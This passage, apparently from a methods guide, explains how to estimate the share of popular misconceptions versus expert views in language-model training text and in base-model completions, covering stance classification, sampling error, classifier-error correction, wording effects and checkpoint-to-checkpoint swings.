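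Xu and colleagues used a similar comparison to find test questions that had leaked into training corpora. For ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the Pile contained nearly complete copies of 1.4% of the sampled questions, and DCLM-baseline contained 32.6%. Across all 24 tests they checked, about 83% of the copied questions in DCLM-baseline appeared with the correct answer in the same format. A testbed of popular misconceptions needs this check, because a model that has seen the answers might give the expert view even if the rest of its training text favours the lay view.

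Very low counts can be good evidence that a view is nearly absent from a corpus. Every assertion in a given wording is a match for that wording, so the number of matches is an upper limit on the number of assertions. If a tester searches for a wide range of wordings and finds only a few matches in a trillion tokens, explicit statements of the view are rare in the text. The tester should first check that the search finds a phrase known to be in the text. A high count is much weaker evidence that a view is common, because the matches could all be refutations.

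### When the training text is private

These searches require the training text, which most leading developers do not publish. Elazar and colleagues noted that the developers of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 disclosed little about the sources, size or contents of their training data. Researchers studying such a model have to use a *proxy corpus*, a public collection that probably resembles the private one. RedPajama, for example, is a public reconstruction of the training data of the first Llama models. Elazar and colleagues matched nine of their ten corpora with well-known models, but only three of the nine were the exact versions those models had trained on.

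The choice of proxy corpus can change which side of a claim appears to have majority support. *Diagnosing our datasets* estimated support for ten disputed medical claims in each of three public corpora, Dolma, C4 and RedPajama. For seven of the claims, the majority was on the same side in all three. For example, support for a link between vaccines and autism was 31% in Dolma, 44% in C4 and 25% in RedPajama. The majority changed sides for two claims. Support for the claim that antiperspirant causes breast cancer was 43% in Dolma, 54% in C4 and 47% in RedPajama. Support for the claim that a bleach product called MMS treats autism was 6%, 58% and 5%, but the C4 figure came from only about eight supporting documents. On the remaining claim, C4 was evenly split.

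If one view is much more common than the other in several public corpora, it is probably also more common in a model's private training corpus, at least if that corpus also consists mostly of web pages. A narrow majority in one public corpus is weak evidence. A private corpus may also include licensed books or text written by other models, and its developer may have trained on some sources several times.

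A tester who needs a reliable text share can avoid this problem by choosing a model with public training data. For OLMo 2, the searchable text includes both the original corpus and the post-training examples. The GPT-Neo/J models, whose larger versions were less truthful on TruthfulQA, were trained on the Pile. Researchers could search that corpus for each false answer in TruthfulQA and label the matching documents. This would directly test whether the larger models were repeating claims common in their training text.

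## Classifying which view each document asserts

Phrase searches find documents that contain certain words, but they do not show which view each document asserts. *Stance classification* means labelling each document as supporting a claim, opposing it or taking no side. A tester who wants the text share of the lay view can use it in five steps:

1. Write the lay view as a claim that a document can support or oppose, such as "cracking your knuckles causes arthritis".
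2. Collect documents from the corpus, either by searching for words related to the claim or by sampling at random.
3. Have a language model label each document as supporting the claim, opposing it or doing neither.
4. Have people label some of the same documents without seeing the model's labels, and compare the two.
5. Divide the number of supporting documents by the number that take a side.

A document that denies that cracking knuckles causes arthritis asserts the expert view, which is that the claim is false. Other questions have more than two common answers. Someone who denies that stress causes stomach ulcers may blame bacteria, as doctors do, or spicy food. For such questions, the tester should write one claim for the popular view and another for the expert view, then label every document against both.

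The instructions to the labelling model should specify how to label borderline cases. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, which used this procedure for eight policy issues, told the model not to count a text as discussing an issue if it only covered a related topic. The model had to choose "neutral" if a text balanced conflicting positions, and could choose "support" or "oppose" only if the stance was explicit or strongly implied.

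The labelling model can be small. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) trained one with 355 million parameters to label documents as for, against or neutral. On topics left out of its training, its macro-F1 score, which averages performance over the three labels, was 0.889 out of 1. The labels give only a document's stance, so the tester still needs experts to say which view is right.

### Searching or sampling at random

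A random sample has, on average, the same mix of views as the whole corpus. A tester can draw one in a single pass by *reservoir sampling*. The program puts the first N documents in the sample. After that, the kth document in the corpus replaces a randomly chosen document in the sample with probability N/k. This gives every document in the corpus the same chance of being in the final sample.

Few of the sampled documents are relevant. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* sampled 194,335 documents from the open corpus RefinedWeb, and only 514 of them took a side on restricting migration. Medical myths are much rarer. The estimates in *Diagnosing our datasets* imply that about 500 documents in Dolma take a side on whether magnet therapy helps arthritis. Assuming Dolma's documents average 1,000 tokens, the corpus has about 2.3 billion of them, and a tester would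 have to sample about 900 million to expect 200 relevant ones. For vaccines and autism, the same calculation gives about 3 million.

When a view is rare, the labelling model's mistakes also make up a larger share of the documents it finds. Suppose one document in a thousand supports a claim, and the model wrongly labels one in a thousand of the others as supporting it. About half of its "supports" labels will then be wrong, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) calculates. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searched police crash reports for rare cases, warns that at such low rates even a statistical correction is meaningless unless the classifier almost never gives false alarms.

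Searching by keyword avoids both problems, but the choice of keywords can bias the result. *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text* (King, Lam and Roberts, 2017) reports an experiment in which 43 people, mostly politics students, listed words for finding tweets about the Boston Marathon bombing. The median list had seven words, and 59% of the words appeared on only one person's list. The average sentiment of the tweets that each list retrieved ranged from very negative to fairly positive.

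Opposing sides may also use different words for the same thing. King and colleagues point out that supporters of gay marriage often call it "marriage equality", so a search for "gay marriage" would miss many of them. Similarly, people who sell MMS as a cure probably use that name more often than chemists, who would call it chlorine dioxide.

King and colleagues found that people are bad at recalling keywords but good at recognising them, and designed an algorithm to take advantage of this. It starts with some documents on the topic and trains classifiers to tell them apart from a larger pool. Documents in the pool that the classifiers misclassify as part of the starting set are probably on the same topic. The algorithm lists the words that distinguish these documents from the rest of the pool, and a person picks the useful ones.

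Another option is *semantic search*, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. Rangreji, Zhong and Field (2026), in *The Effect of Document Selection on Query-focused Text Analysis*, compared ways of choosing 1,000 documents from collections of about 171,000 to identify themes. Random samples generally led to the least relevant themes, and keyword searches did better. Rangreji and colleagues recommend semantic search, alone or combined with keyword search, but they did not test whether each method preserved the proportions of opposing views. If the query is the lay claim itself, the highest-ranked documents may be those that repeat it.

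A reasonable compromise is to label a random sample of the documents that match neutral search terms, then repeat this with different terms. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, dropped some of the retrieved documents about Supreme Court cases and recalculated. This is a weaker check because it can't reveal a bias that affects the whole search.

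### Twelve disputed medical claims

*Diagnosing our datasets* used keyword searches to study 12 disputed or debunked claims:

- Vaccines cause autism, and vaccines contain microchips.
- Chelation, a treatment that removes heavy metals from the body, works for autism, and it works for cancer.
- MMS treats autism, Gerson therapy (a special diet) treats cancer, magnet therapy treats arthritis, and ivermectin treats COVID.
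- Fluoridated water causes cancer, antiperspirant causes breast cancer, masks reduce oxygen levels, and 5G is linked to COVID.

The study compared three corpora with models trained on them or on similar data:

| Corpus | Tokens | Model tested |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama | 1.2 trillion | Alpaca (7 billion parameters) |
| Dolma | 2.3 trillion | OLMo Instruct (7 billion) |
| C4 | 0.15 trillion | Flan T5 (11 billion) |

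It also tested Llama 3.1 Instruct, whose training data is private, and several models adapted for medicine. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

For each claim, the researchers found the documents that contained both of its keywords, such as "fluoride" and "cancer". Many of these documents mentioned the two words in unrelated places, so the researchers selected up to 100 in which the words were within 200 characters of each other. OpenAI's GPT-4o then labelled each of these as "support", "against" or "unknown". From the labels, they calculated two quantities:

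support ratio = supporting / (supporting + opposing)

support count = (supporting / all labelled) × (share of scanned documents with the keywords close together) × (number of documents with both keywords)

Suppose 200,000 documents contain both keywords, and the keywords are close together in a quarter of those scanned. Of 100 labelled documents, 20 support the claim, 30 oppose it and 50 are unknown. The support ratio, which is the claim's text share measured in documents, is 20/(20 + 30), or 40%. The support count is 0.2 × 0.25 × 200,000, or 10,000 documents.

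The table gives the support ratio for four of the claims, with the support count in brackets:

| Claim | Dolma | C4 | RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluoridated water causes cancer | 61% (5,000) | 75% (130) | 56% (3,300) |
| Magnet therapy treats arthritis | 66% (330) | 95% (45) | 54% (83) |
| Gerson therapy treats cancer | 52% (7,200) | 50% (150) | 57% (1,800) |
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% (46,000) | 44% (700) | 25% (19,000) |

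Only the claims about fluoridated water and magnet therapy had majority support in all three corpora. *Diagnosing our datasets* describes their ratios as the highest across the corpora, although Gerson therapy had a slightly higher ratio than either in RedPajama. Documents supporting the disputed claims came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles.

Of the Dolma documents that took a side on the well-established claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is safe and effective against measles, 17% were against it, mostly because of personal anecdotes.

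GPT-4o labelled a substantial fraction of the documents "unknown". When the researchers read some of these, they found mostly low-quality pages, such as long lists of terms, and many near-copies. Leaving such pages out of the ratio is sensible, since they assert neither view. But the category may also contain documents whose stance GPT-4o failed to recognise, and the study reports no human check of the stance labels. The researchers did check GPT-4o's judgments of models' explanations of medical abbreviations, which matched people's on 98% of 50 examples. That task is probably easier than judging a web page's stance.

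### Support ratio and support count

The researchers asked the models about each claim both directly ("Is there any evidence that X causes Y?") and with a question that assumed the claim was true ("How does X cause Y?"). Across the four general-purpose models, 10% of the answers to direct questions supported the claim, compared with 31% of the answers to questions that assumed it.

They gave each answer 0 points if it denied the claim, 1 if it was neutral and 2 if it supported the claim, and added up the points for the two questions. The correlation between these scores and the support ratio was 0.28, while the correlation with the support count was −0.20. They also split the claims into a lower and an upper half by each measure and compared the average scores:

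| Model | Lower half by ratio | Upper half by ratio | Lower half by count | Upper half by count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo Instruct | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Alpaca | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

The ratio may be the better guide because a question about vaccines and autism already contains the topic, so the model's answer depends on what usually follows in text about that topic. The amount of text on other topics matters less. Dolma has about 140 times as many documents supporting the vaccine claim as the magnet therapy claim, but documents opposing the vaccine claim outnumber the supporting ones by more than two to one. Alpaca, OLMo Instruct and Flan T5 all failed to deny the claims about magnet therapy and fluoridated water.

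However, this comparison rests on 12 claims and two models, and the study describes neither correlation as strong. With 12 claims, a correlation would have to reach about 0.59 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Even if the 24 pairs of claims and models were independent, it would have to reach about 0.41. OLMo Instruct's averages of 0.33 and 0.67 correspond to totals of 2 and 4 points across the six claims in each half, so a single answer changing from denial to support would account for the whole difference.

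The ratio is still the right measure of text share, because text share is a proportion. The count shows whether a corpus contains enough text on a question for the ratio to mean much. For example, the 95% support for magnet therapy in C4 comes from only about 47 documents that took a side.

### How many documents to label

If n randomly chosen documents take a side and a proportion p of them support the claim, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

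p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 200 documents split evenly between two views, the estimated share for each view is 50% plus or minus 7 percentage points. The margin is about 14 points with 50 documents, 10 with 100, 5 with 400 and 3 with 1,000. The margin for the text gap is twice as large, because with only two views the gap is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, where p is the share for one view.

Only documents that take a side count towards n. If half the documents a tester retrieves are irrelevant or neutral, the tester needs to label about 400 to get 200 that count.

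*Diagnosing our datasets* labelled at most 100 documents per claim in each corpus, so many of its ratios are imprecise. For fluoridated water in Dolma, the interval around 61% is about 51% to 71% if all 100 documents took a side, and about 47% to 75% if only 50 did. For antiperspirant in Dolma, the interval around 43% reaches at least 53%, so Dolma and C4 may not have had majorities on opposite sides of that claim.

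The formula assumes random sampling. A search tool that returns its first 100 matches may return dozens of pages from one website, and those 100 matches then provide less information than 100 independent pages. A tester can allow for this by repeatedly resampling whole websites and recording how much the share varies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) similarly resampled whole scientific papers, because it had many comments on each one.

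### Correcting for labelling errors

Labelling more documents reduces sampling error, but not the bias from a classifier that makes more mistakes on one side than on the other. To measure these mistakes, the tester compares the classifier's labels with human ones and estimates two quantities. *Sensitivity* is the share of supporting documents that the classifier labels correctly, and *specificity* is the share of opposing documents that it labels correctly.

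Let p be the true share of supporting documents and q the share that the classifier reports. The classifier's "supporting" pile contains the supporting documents it recognised and the opposing documents it got wrong:

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Medical researchers use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test, as *The apparent prevalence, the true prevalence* explains.

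Suppose the classifier labels 40% of documents as supporting the lay view, with a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.80. The corrected share is (0.40 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.88 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.20/0.68, or about 0.29. In a sample of 1,000 documents, about 294 would truly support the lay view and 706 would oppose it. The classifier would correctly label 259 of the supporting documents and mislabel 141 of the opposing ones as supporting, giving the original 400. The correction changes the text gap from −20 points to −41.

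*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect classifier overestimates a view's share when the true share is low and underestimates it when the true share is high. The classifier in this example overestimates shares below 62.5% and underestimates shares above it. If the true share were 45%, it would report about 51%, so a minority view would appear to be the majority view.

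The correction can be large. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a language model to look for signs of vulnerability in 2,977 UK police incident logs. Correction lowered the share of logs with evidence of mental ill health from 29.4% to 22.9%, and the share with evidence of homelessness from 9.7% to 2.9%.

Correcting the estimate also makes it less precise, because the tester knows the sensitivity and specificity only approximately. Writing Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected share as

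[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of documents the classifier labelled, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of opposing and supporting documents that people labelled. With n = 200 and m₀ = m₁ = 100, the example gives 29% plus or minus 13 points, almost twice the margin of the uncorrected figure. Labelling millions more documents with the classifier would reduce the margin only to about 9 points.

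This classifier may not be worth using for a single claim. People could estimate the share directly to within about 6 points by labelling 200 random documents that took a side. A classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 would reduce that margin to about 4 points with the same number of human labels, if it labelled enough documents.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against measuring the classifier's errors once and reusing the figures for every claim without a specific justification. In the example, if the specificity for a new claim were 0.90 instead of 0.80, the corrected share would be 38% instead of 29%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* applied error rates from 164 labelled pairs of comments to 65,704 pairs, and acknowledged that the assumption of equal error rates was plausible but untested for some of them.

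The two-label formula also doesn't account for documents that take no side. If the classifier sometimes labels these as supporting or opposing, the tester needs to measure how often the classifier assigns each of the three labels to documents of each true label, then solve for all three shares together.

### Documents that are hard to label

People often disagree about which view a document asserts, so their labels are an imperfect standard for judging a classifier. *Cohen's kappa* measures agreement between two people on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.89 across eight policy issues. On a set of news search results about controversial topics described in *Perspectives in Play* (2025), three annotators scored only 0.35 on a similar measure. Those documents averaged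 1,200 tokens, and annotators can more easily disagree about the main point of a long document.

Balanced reporting is one source of disagreement. An article might quote a grandmother who warns against cracking your knuckles and a doctor who says it is harmless. It should count as neutral if it mentions both views without asserting either, but if it ends by explaining why the doctor is right, it asserts the expert view.

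A single label works badly for a forum thread where 12 people assert the lay view and three correct them. Labelling the thread as supporting the lay view leaves out the three corrections, although the model learned from them too. The tester can split long documents into passages and label each one, but the passages must be long enough to include any correction. An article that debunks a myth may open with several paragraphs describing it, and a classifier given only these will probably label the article as supporting the myth. Such mistakes lower the classifier's specificity and inflate the lay view's share.

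Satire causes similar mistakes. A spoof news report about a man whose hands fell off after years of knuckle-cracking appears to support the claim, but its writer is mocking it. Giving the classifier the web address as well as the text could help it recognise a satirical site. It is less clear how to count such a report, because the model trains on the same words whether or not the writer meant them. A tester could label satire separately and calculate the text share with and without it.

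Experts often hedge. A medical paper may report "no significant association between knuckle-cracking and arthritis in this sample" and call for further research, while a blog post says that cracking your knuckles ruins your joints. If the classifier's instructions require an unambiguous stance, it may label the paper neutral. Suppose 40 documents assert the lay view and 60 assert the expert view, and the classifier labels 10% of the first group and 40% of the second neutral. That leaves 36 documents for each view, so the lay view's share appears to be 50% instead of 40%.

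Classifiers can miss one view more often than another. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* tested its classifier of political leaning on news articles, and the classifier recognised 75% of right-leaning articles but only 59% of left-leaning ones. It often labelled the articles it missed as neutral.

The tester can reduce the problem by adding an instruction to count a report of no evidence for the claim as opposing the claim. If some documents remain unclear, the tester can calculate the lay view's share twice, counting them all as lay the first time and all as expert the second. With 40 lay documents, 40 expert documents and 20 unclear ones, the lay view's share is between 40% and 60%, so these labels can't show which view is more common.

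## Completion rates of base models

Outsiders can't label the training documents of models such as Llama because they don't have the text. They can still give such a model the opening of a passage and see how it continues. The *completion rate* of a view is the share of a base model's continuations that express it, measured by probability or by counting samples.

### Why continuations might follow the corpus

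Training rewards a base model for matching the frequencies in its text. Suppose an opening occurs many times in a corpus. A fraction s of the passages that begin with it go on to assert the lay view, and the rest assert the expert view. If the model gives the lay view a probability of q, its average penalty is

−[s·log q + (1 − s)·log(1 − q)]

The penalty is smallest when q equals s. If s is 0.3, the penalty is 0.61 at q = 0.3, 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.76 at q = 0.1. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes this kind of penalty as a measure of coverage, because a model can only keep it low by giving some probability to as much of the text as possible.

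Most openings occur only once, so the model has to generalise. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why the match might extend from single tokens to the meaning of whole answers. If a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on a set of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time, it could lower its penalty by making all wordings of that answer slightly less likely. The researchers argue that training rarely misses such an easy improvement, provided the model can predict its answer before it starts writing.

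Over 650 experiments tested this on maths and trivia questions. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated; for example, answers they gave 70% of the time were right about 70% of the time. Base models that reasoned step by step were poorly calibrated on maths, and many post-trained models were overconfident. A tester who wants a completion rate should therefore use a base model and short, direct continuations.

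However, Nakkiran and colleagues compared the models' answers with correct answers rather than with the training text. The correct answers probably match the text on most trivia, but they differ from it where the text mostly repeats a popular misconception.

*Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) looked more directly at frequency. In general English, "may" expresses possibility ("it may rain") in about 83% of its uses, and "must" usually expresses something like obligation. Models trained on general text to predict the next word followed these frequencies, but only when the sentence gave no other clue to the meaning. The study assumed that the models' training text had the same frequencies as published counts, and word senses are much simpler than disputed claims. Still, it suggests that a completion rate reflects overall frequency only if the prompt contains few other clues.

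### Sampling continuations or scoring fixed answers

One way to measure a completion rate is to sample many continuations of the same opening and label each by the view it asserts. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question and, for most question types, used a second language model to group them by meaning.

If 60 of 200 continuations assert the lay view, 40 assert the expert view and 100 assert neither, the completion rates are 30% and 20%. Text share counts only text that takes a side, so the comparable figure for the lay view is 60 out of 100, or 60%. This figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, the same as for 100 labelled documents.

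*Temperature* controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, while lower temperatures exaggerate the lead of the most likely wording, as do the common methods that discard unlikely tokens. Like a passage cut from a document, a continuation must be long enough to include any correction. But errors build up in long continuations because the model is continuing its own output, whereas in training it continued real text. A few sentences is a reasonable compromise.

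The other way is to write the answers in advance and score them. For an answer a made of tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, the tester adds up the log-probabilities:

log P(a | prompt) = log P(a₁ | prompt) + log P(a₂ | prompt, a₁) + …

Scoring an answer directly has no sampling error, and it works for rare views. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand would appear once in a thousand samples on average, while scoring gives its probability in one pass. However, scoring covers only the wordings the tester thought of.

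### A mixture over kinds of document

People write differently in forums, textbooks and news reports, and they also tend to assert different things. A prompt contains clues about what kind of document it comes from. If c stands for a kind of document, the probability of view A is

P(A | prompt) = Σ P(c | prompt) · P(A | c, prompt)

where the sum runs over all kinds of document. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) proposed a similar account, in which a model infers a hidden concept from its prompt and continues accordingly. That account assumes the model fits its training text exactly, which real models do only approximately.

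In an invented example, forums give the expert view 20% of the time and textbooks give it 95% of the time.

| Prompt | Weight on forums | Weight on textbooks | Completion rate of the expert view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum-like | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 95% = 27.5% |
| Textbook-like | 10% | 90% | 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 95% = 87.5% |

Both rows use the same corpus. If forums supply 80% of the text that takes a side on the question, the expert view's text share is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 95%, or 35%. Neither prompt gives this figure, because a prompt would do so only if it led the model to put a weight of exactly 80% on forums.

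Small clues in the prompt can change the weights a lot. By Bayes' rule, P(c | prompt) is proportional to P(c) · P(prompt | c). Forums start with odds of 4 to 1 in this example, so an opening that is 2.25 times as common in forums as in textbooks raises the odds to 9 to 1, which is the 90% in the first row. Casual spelling could easily be that much more common in forums. A question that looks neutral may also shift the weights. "Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?" is a likely heading for a health page that goes on to answer no, so a model might complete it with the expert view more often than that view appears in the corpus as a whole.

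*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) showed the effect of such clues in a model trained mostly on documents that began with the name of their source website. The model answered 53.6% of commonsense questions correctly with the name of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, in the prompt, 60.9% with the name of a trivia site, and 54.7% with no name. For a model trained in the ordinary way, website names changed scores on such tests by an average of only 0.1 points, so they are a weak clue for most models. Style and vocabulary are present in all training text and are probably stronger clues.

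A model may also carry over what it has learned about a kind of writer from one topic to another. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) trained small models on equations, each beginning with the name of an invented author. Some authors usually used an operator correctly, and others usually gave it a wrong meaning. The researchers then tested the models on an operator that certain authors had never used in training. If the training text included a group of generally reliable authors, the models gave the correct answer a higher probability when the named author had been more reliable with other operators. Similarly, a textbook-like prompt might produce the expert view on a question that no textbook in the corpus discusses. The completion rate would then reflect the general reliability of textbooks and would not match any count of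 text on that question.

### One wording against five

Suppose half the training passages that begin "Cracking your knuckles" continue with "causes arthritis", the popular view. The other half give the expert view in five equally common wordings, such as "is harmless" and "does no damage". A model that matches these frequencies gives "causes arthritis" a probability of 0.5 and each expert wording 0.1.

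If the lay view has one wording with a probability of 0.5 and the expert view has five with a probability of 0.1 each, a tester who compares one wording from each side will find that the lay view appears to have 83% of the support. This is *mass splitting*, where the expert view's probability is divided among several wordings and the tester counts only one of them. With N equally common expert wordings and the same total probability for both views, the lay view would appear to have a share of N/(N + 1). Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings gives each view 0.5.

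*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described the same problem in multiple-choice tests, where "computer" may lose probability to "PC" although both are right. For popular misconceptions, the error probably favours the lay view, as it does in phrase counts, because corrections are worded in more varied ways. Taking only the model's most likely continuation doesn't avoid the problem, since in the arthritis example it would be "causes arthritis" every time.

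Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, measured how much comparing a correct solution with only one incorrect solution can overstate the correct solution's share of the probability. The models learned from maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. For the largest model in the main experiment (86 million parameters), the correct solution had 77.6% of the probability when compared only with the incorrect solution in the training text. Its share fell to 59.0% when Krestnikov included every incorrect solution that the error generator could have produced, about 12 per problem. In another experiment, the errors followed either one wrong rule or two. With two rules, the correct solution was more probable in 79% of one-to-one comparisons, up from 47% with one rule, but its share against all the incorrect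 solutions combined stayed at about 48%.

Summing the probabilities of different wordings has its own drawback in small models, which spread some probability over strings that never appeared in their training text. When Krestnikov trained models only on correct solutions, the smallest (3.5 million parameters) still assigned about 36% of the summed probability to incorrect ones, whereas the 86-million-parameter model assigned them 0.3%. If a tester lists one wording for the lay view and fifty for the expert view, the sums from a weak model may therefore overstate how strongly its training text represents the expert view.

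A tester can't list every wording of a claim, but can check whether the missing ones could affect the result. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that they can't change which answer is most probable if the remaining probability is smaller than the gap between the top two. If the listed lay wordings add up to 0.60 and the expert wordings to 0.25, the remaining 0.15 is less than the gap of 0.35, so the lay view must be ahead. Its share could be anywhere from 60% to 75%, depending on how much of the remainder belongs to it. If the sums are 0.30 and 0.10, the remaining 0.60 could easily reverse the result, and the tester should sample continuations instead.

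### Answer length and prompt format

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) notes that comparing answers by total log-probability often favours the shortest one, because every extra token lowers the total. The usual remedy is to divide the total by the answer's length. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, mentions the argument that length should be measured in characters because different models split the same text into different tokens.

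Dividing by length can help to pick the right answer in a test, but it doesn't give a share of anything. In this invented example, it reverses the result:

| | Lay answer | Expert answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 2 | 8 |
| Probability | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Log-probability | −1.61 | −3.00 |
| Log-probability per token | −0.80 | −0.37 |

The model would write the lay answer four times as often, but the expert answer scores higher per token. Another adjustment corrects for words that are common everywhere by subtracting the answer's log-probability without the question. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* that this can produce "probabilities" above 1. For a completion rate, the tester should use the unadjusted probabilities.

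Long answers have low probabilities largely because they can be worded in more ways, so summing over wordings also removes much of the length effect, though some may remain. In one of Krestnikov's experiments, each problem had one correct and one incorrect solution, equally common in the training text, and the incorrect ones were about half a token shorter on average. The correct solutions got between 43.5% and 48.8% of the probability, depending on model size. For problems whose two solutions were equally long, the range was 46.7% to 49.3%. Listing answers of similar length for both views therefore helps.

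Labelling the answers A and B and scoring only the letters would avoid both splitting and length effects. But on models with 2 billion parameters, Qian and colleagues found this format the least informative of the three they tried, though it did better on models with 7 to 9 billion. The format could also make the expert view look more common than it is, because lettered options appear mostly in exams and quizzes, whose answer keys usually follow experts.

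Solved examples create a similar difficulty. Qian and colleagues recommend putting five in the prompt, because a base model may not otherwise recognise the task. But five correct answers are also evidence that the document is reliable. A tester who needs examples could try one set from forums and another from reference works, and see how much the result changes.

These choices can determine the results. Qian and colleagues scored six Norwegian models with two set-ups that differed in answer format, length adjustment and other details, and the second ranking was largely the reverse of the first.

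### Sudden swings between checkpoints

Developers save copies of a model, called *checkpoints*, at intervals during training. If a completion rate measured the balance of views in the corpus, neighbouring checkpoints should give nearly the same result. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that on some tests they do not. The paper studied the base models OLMo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion), whose developers publish the training data and many checkpoints.

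One test checks whether a model labels claims by whether they are true or by whether they sound true. The prompt contains correctly labelled claims that are obviously true or obviously false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", so the examples fit both rules equally well. The model then labels a claim on which the rules disagree. These claims were 287 surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, and 277 common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles. In both families of models, accuracy rose and fell from checkpoint to checkpoint instead of improving steadily during training.

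The most extreme swing in accuracy that Wen, Wu and colleagues describe was on an arithmetic test. The answers to the example problems were 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the next problem broke the pattern. After "8 − 7", "1 + 1" and "192 − 189", the model might see "68 − 60", where 4 continues the pattern and 8 is correct. The larger OLMo 3 model was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its accuracy also swung on puzzles that had a tempting wrong answer but no examples, so the swings do not depend on a pattern in the prompt.

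The corpus can't have changed much between these checkpoints. The developers had shuffled the data, so the extra 20 billion tokens were about 1% more of the same mixture. If the model had already been trained on 500 passages about some question, the extra tokens would have added about five more.

Wen, Wu and colleagues checked several other explanations:

- They averaged results over four random selections of examples, and the same checkpoints gave steady scores on ten ordinary datasets, so general measurement noise is unlikely.
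- The swings also appeared in the difference between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers. They were therefore not just small changes that tipped an answer from wrong to right.
- One more training step barely changed the probabilities, even with an unusually large step size, which rules out jitter from one step to the next.
- Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

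The paper suggests that simple and more general ways of solving a task compete for limited capacity in the model, and that recent training data may determine which one the model uses. In a small experiment, choosing what the model trained on next could steer it toward either solution on the arithmetic test. This supports the idea, but the experiment covered only one task. Larger models gave the general solution more often but still switched between the two on harder tasks.

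Average scores on ordinary benchmarks hide much of this instability. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's score on a set of science questions varied by only 1.7 points over its last 30 checkpoints. But *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (Nishida, Isonuma and Oda, 2025) tracked a 13-billion-parameter model's answers to individual questions and found that many kept switching between right and wrong long after the early stages of training. Larger models were not reliably steadier. A completion rate for one disputed claim is more like a score on a single question than a benchmark average.

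A single checkpoint's completion rate is therefore a poor measure of the balance of views in a fixed corpus, because it also depends on the model's state when that checkpoint was saved. The rates may be especially unstable on questions where the public and experts disagree, because the popular answer often sounds truer than the expert one. However, none of these tests directly measured completion rates for popular and expert views, and those rates might vary less between checkpoints.

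### Making the measure usable

A tester can deal with most of these problems by measuring the completion rate with several prompts and several checkpoints, and by summing over wordings each time. Suppose this gives the following shares for the lay view, out of the continuations that take a side (invented figures):

| Opening in the style of | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Average |
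|---|---|---|---|---|
| A forum post | 70% | 74% | 66% | 70% |
| A news report | 48% | 30% | 54% | 44% |
| A textbook | 14% | 10% | 12% | 12% |

The lay view is clearly ahead in forum-like text and clearly behind in textbook-like text. The result for news varies across checkpoints, and the tester would have missed this by testing only one, even with several wordings of the prompt. When Wen, Wu and colleagues paraphrased a dataset, results on the original and the paraphrase rose and fell together across checkpoints. Several paraphrases can therefore agree at one checkpoint and all be far from the result at the next.

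The tester should report the separate figures as well as the average, because if a model alternates between two states, the average may describe neither. The three arithmetic scores of 81%, 0% and 81.7%, for example, average 54%, which is far from all three. It also helps to choose checkpoints from a long stretch of training, since checkpoints close together may happen to be in the same state.

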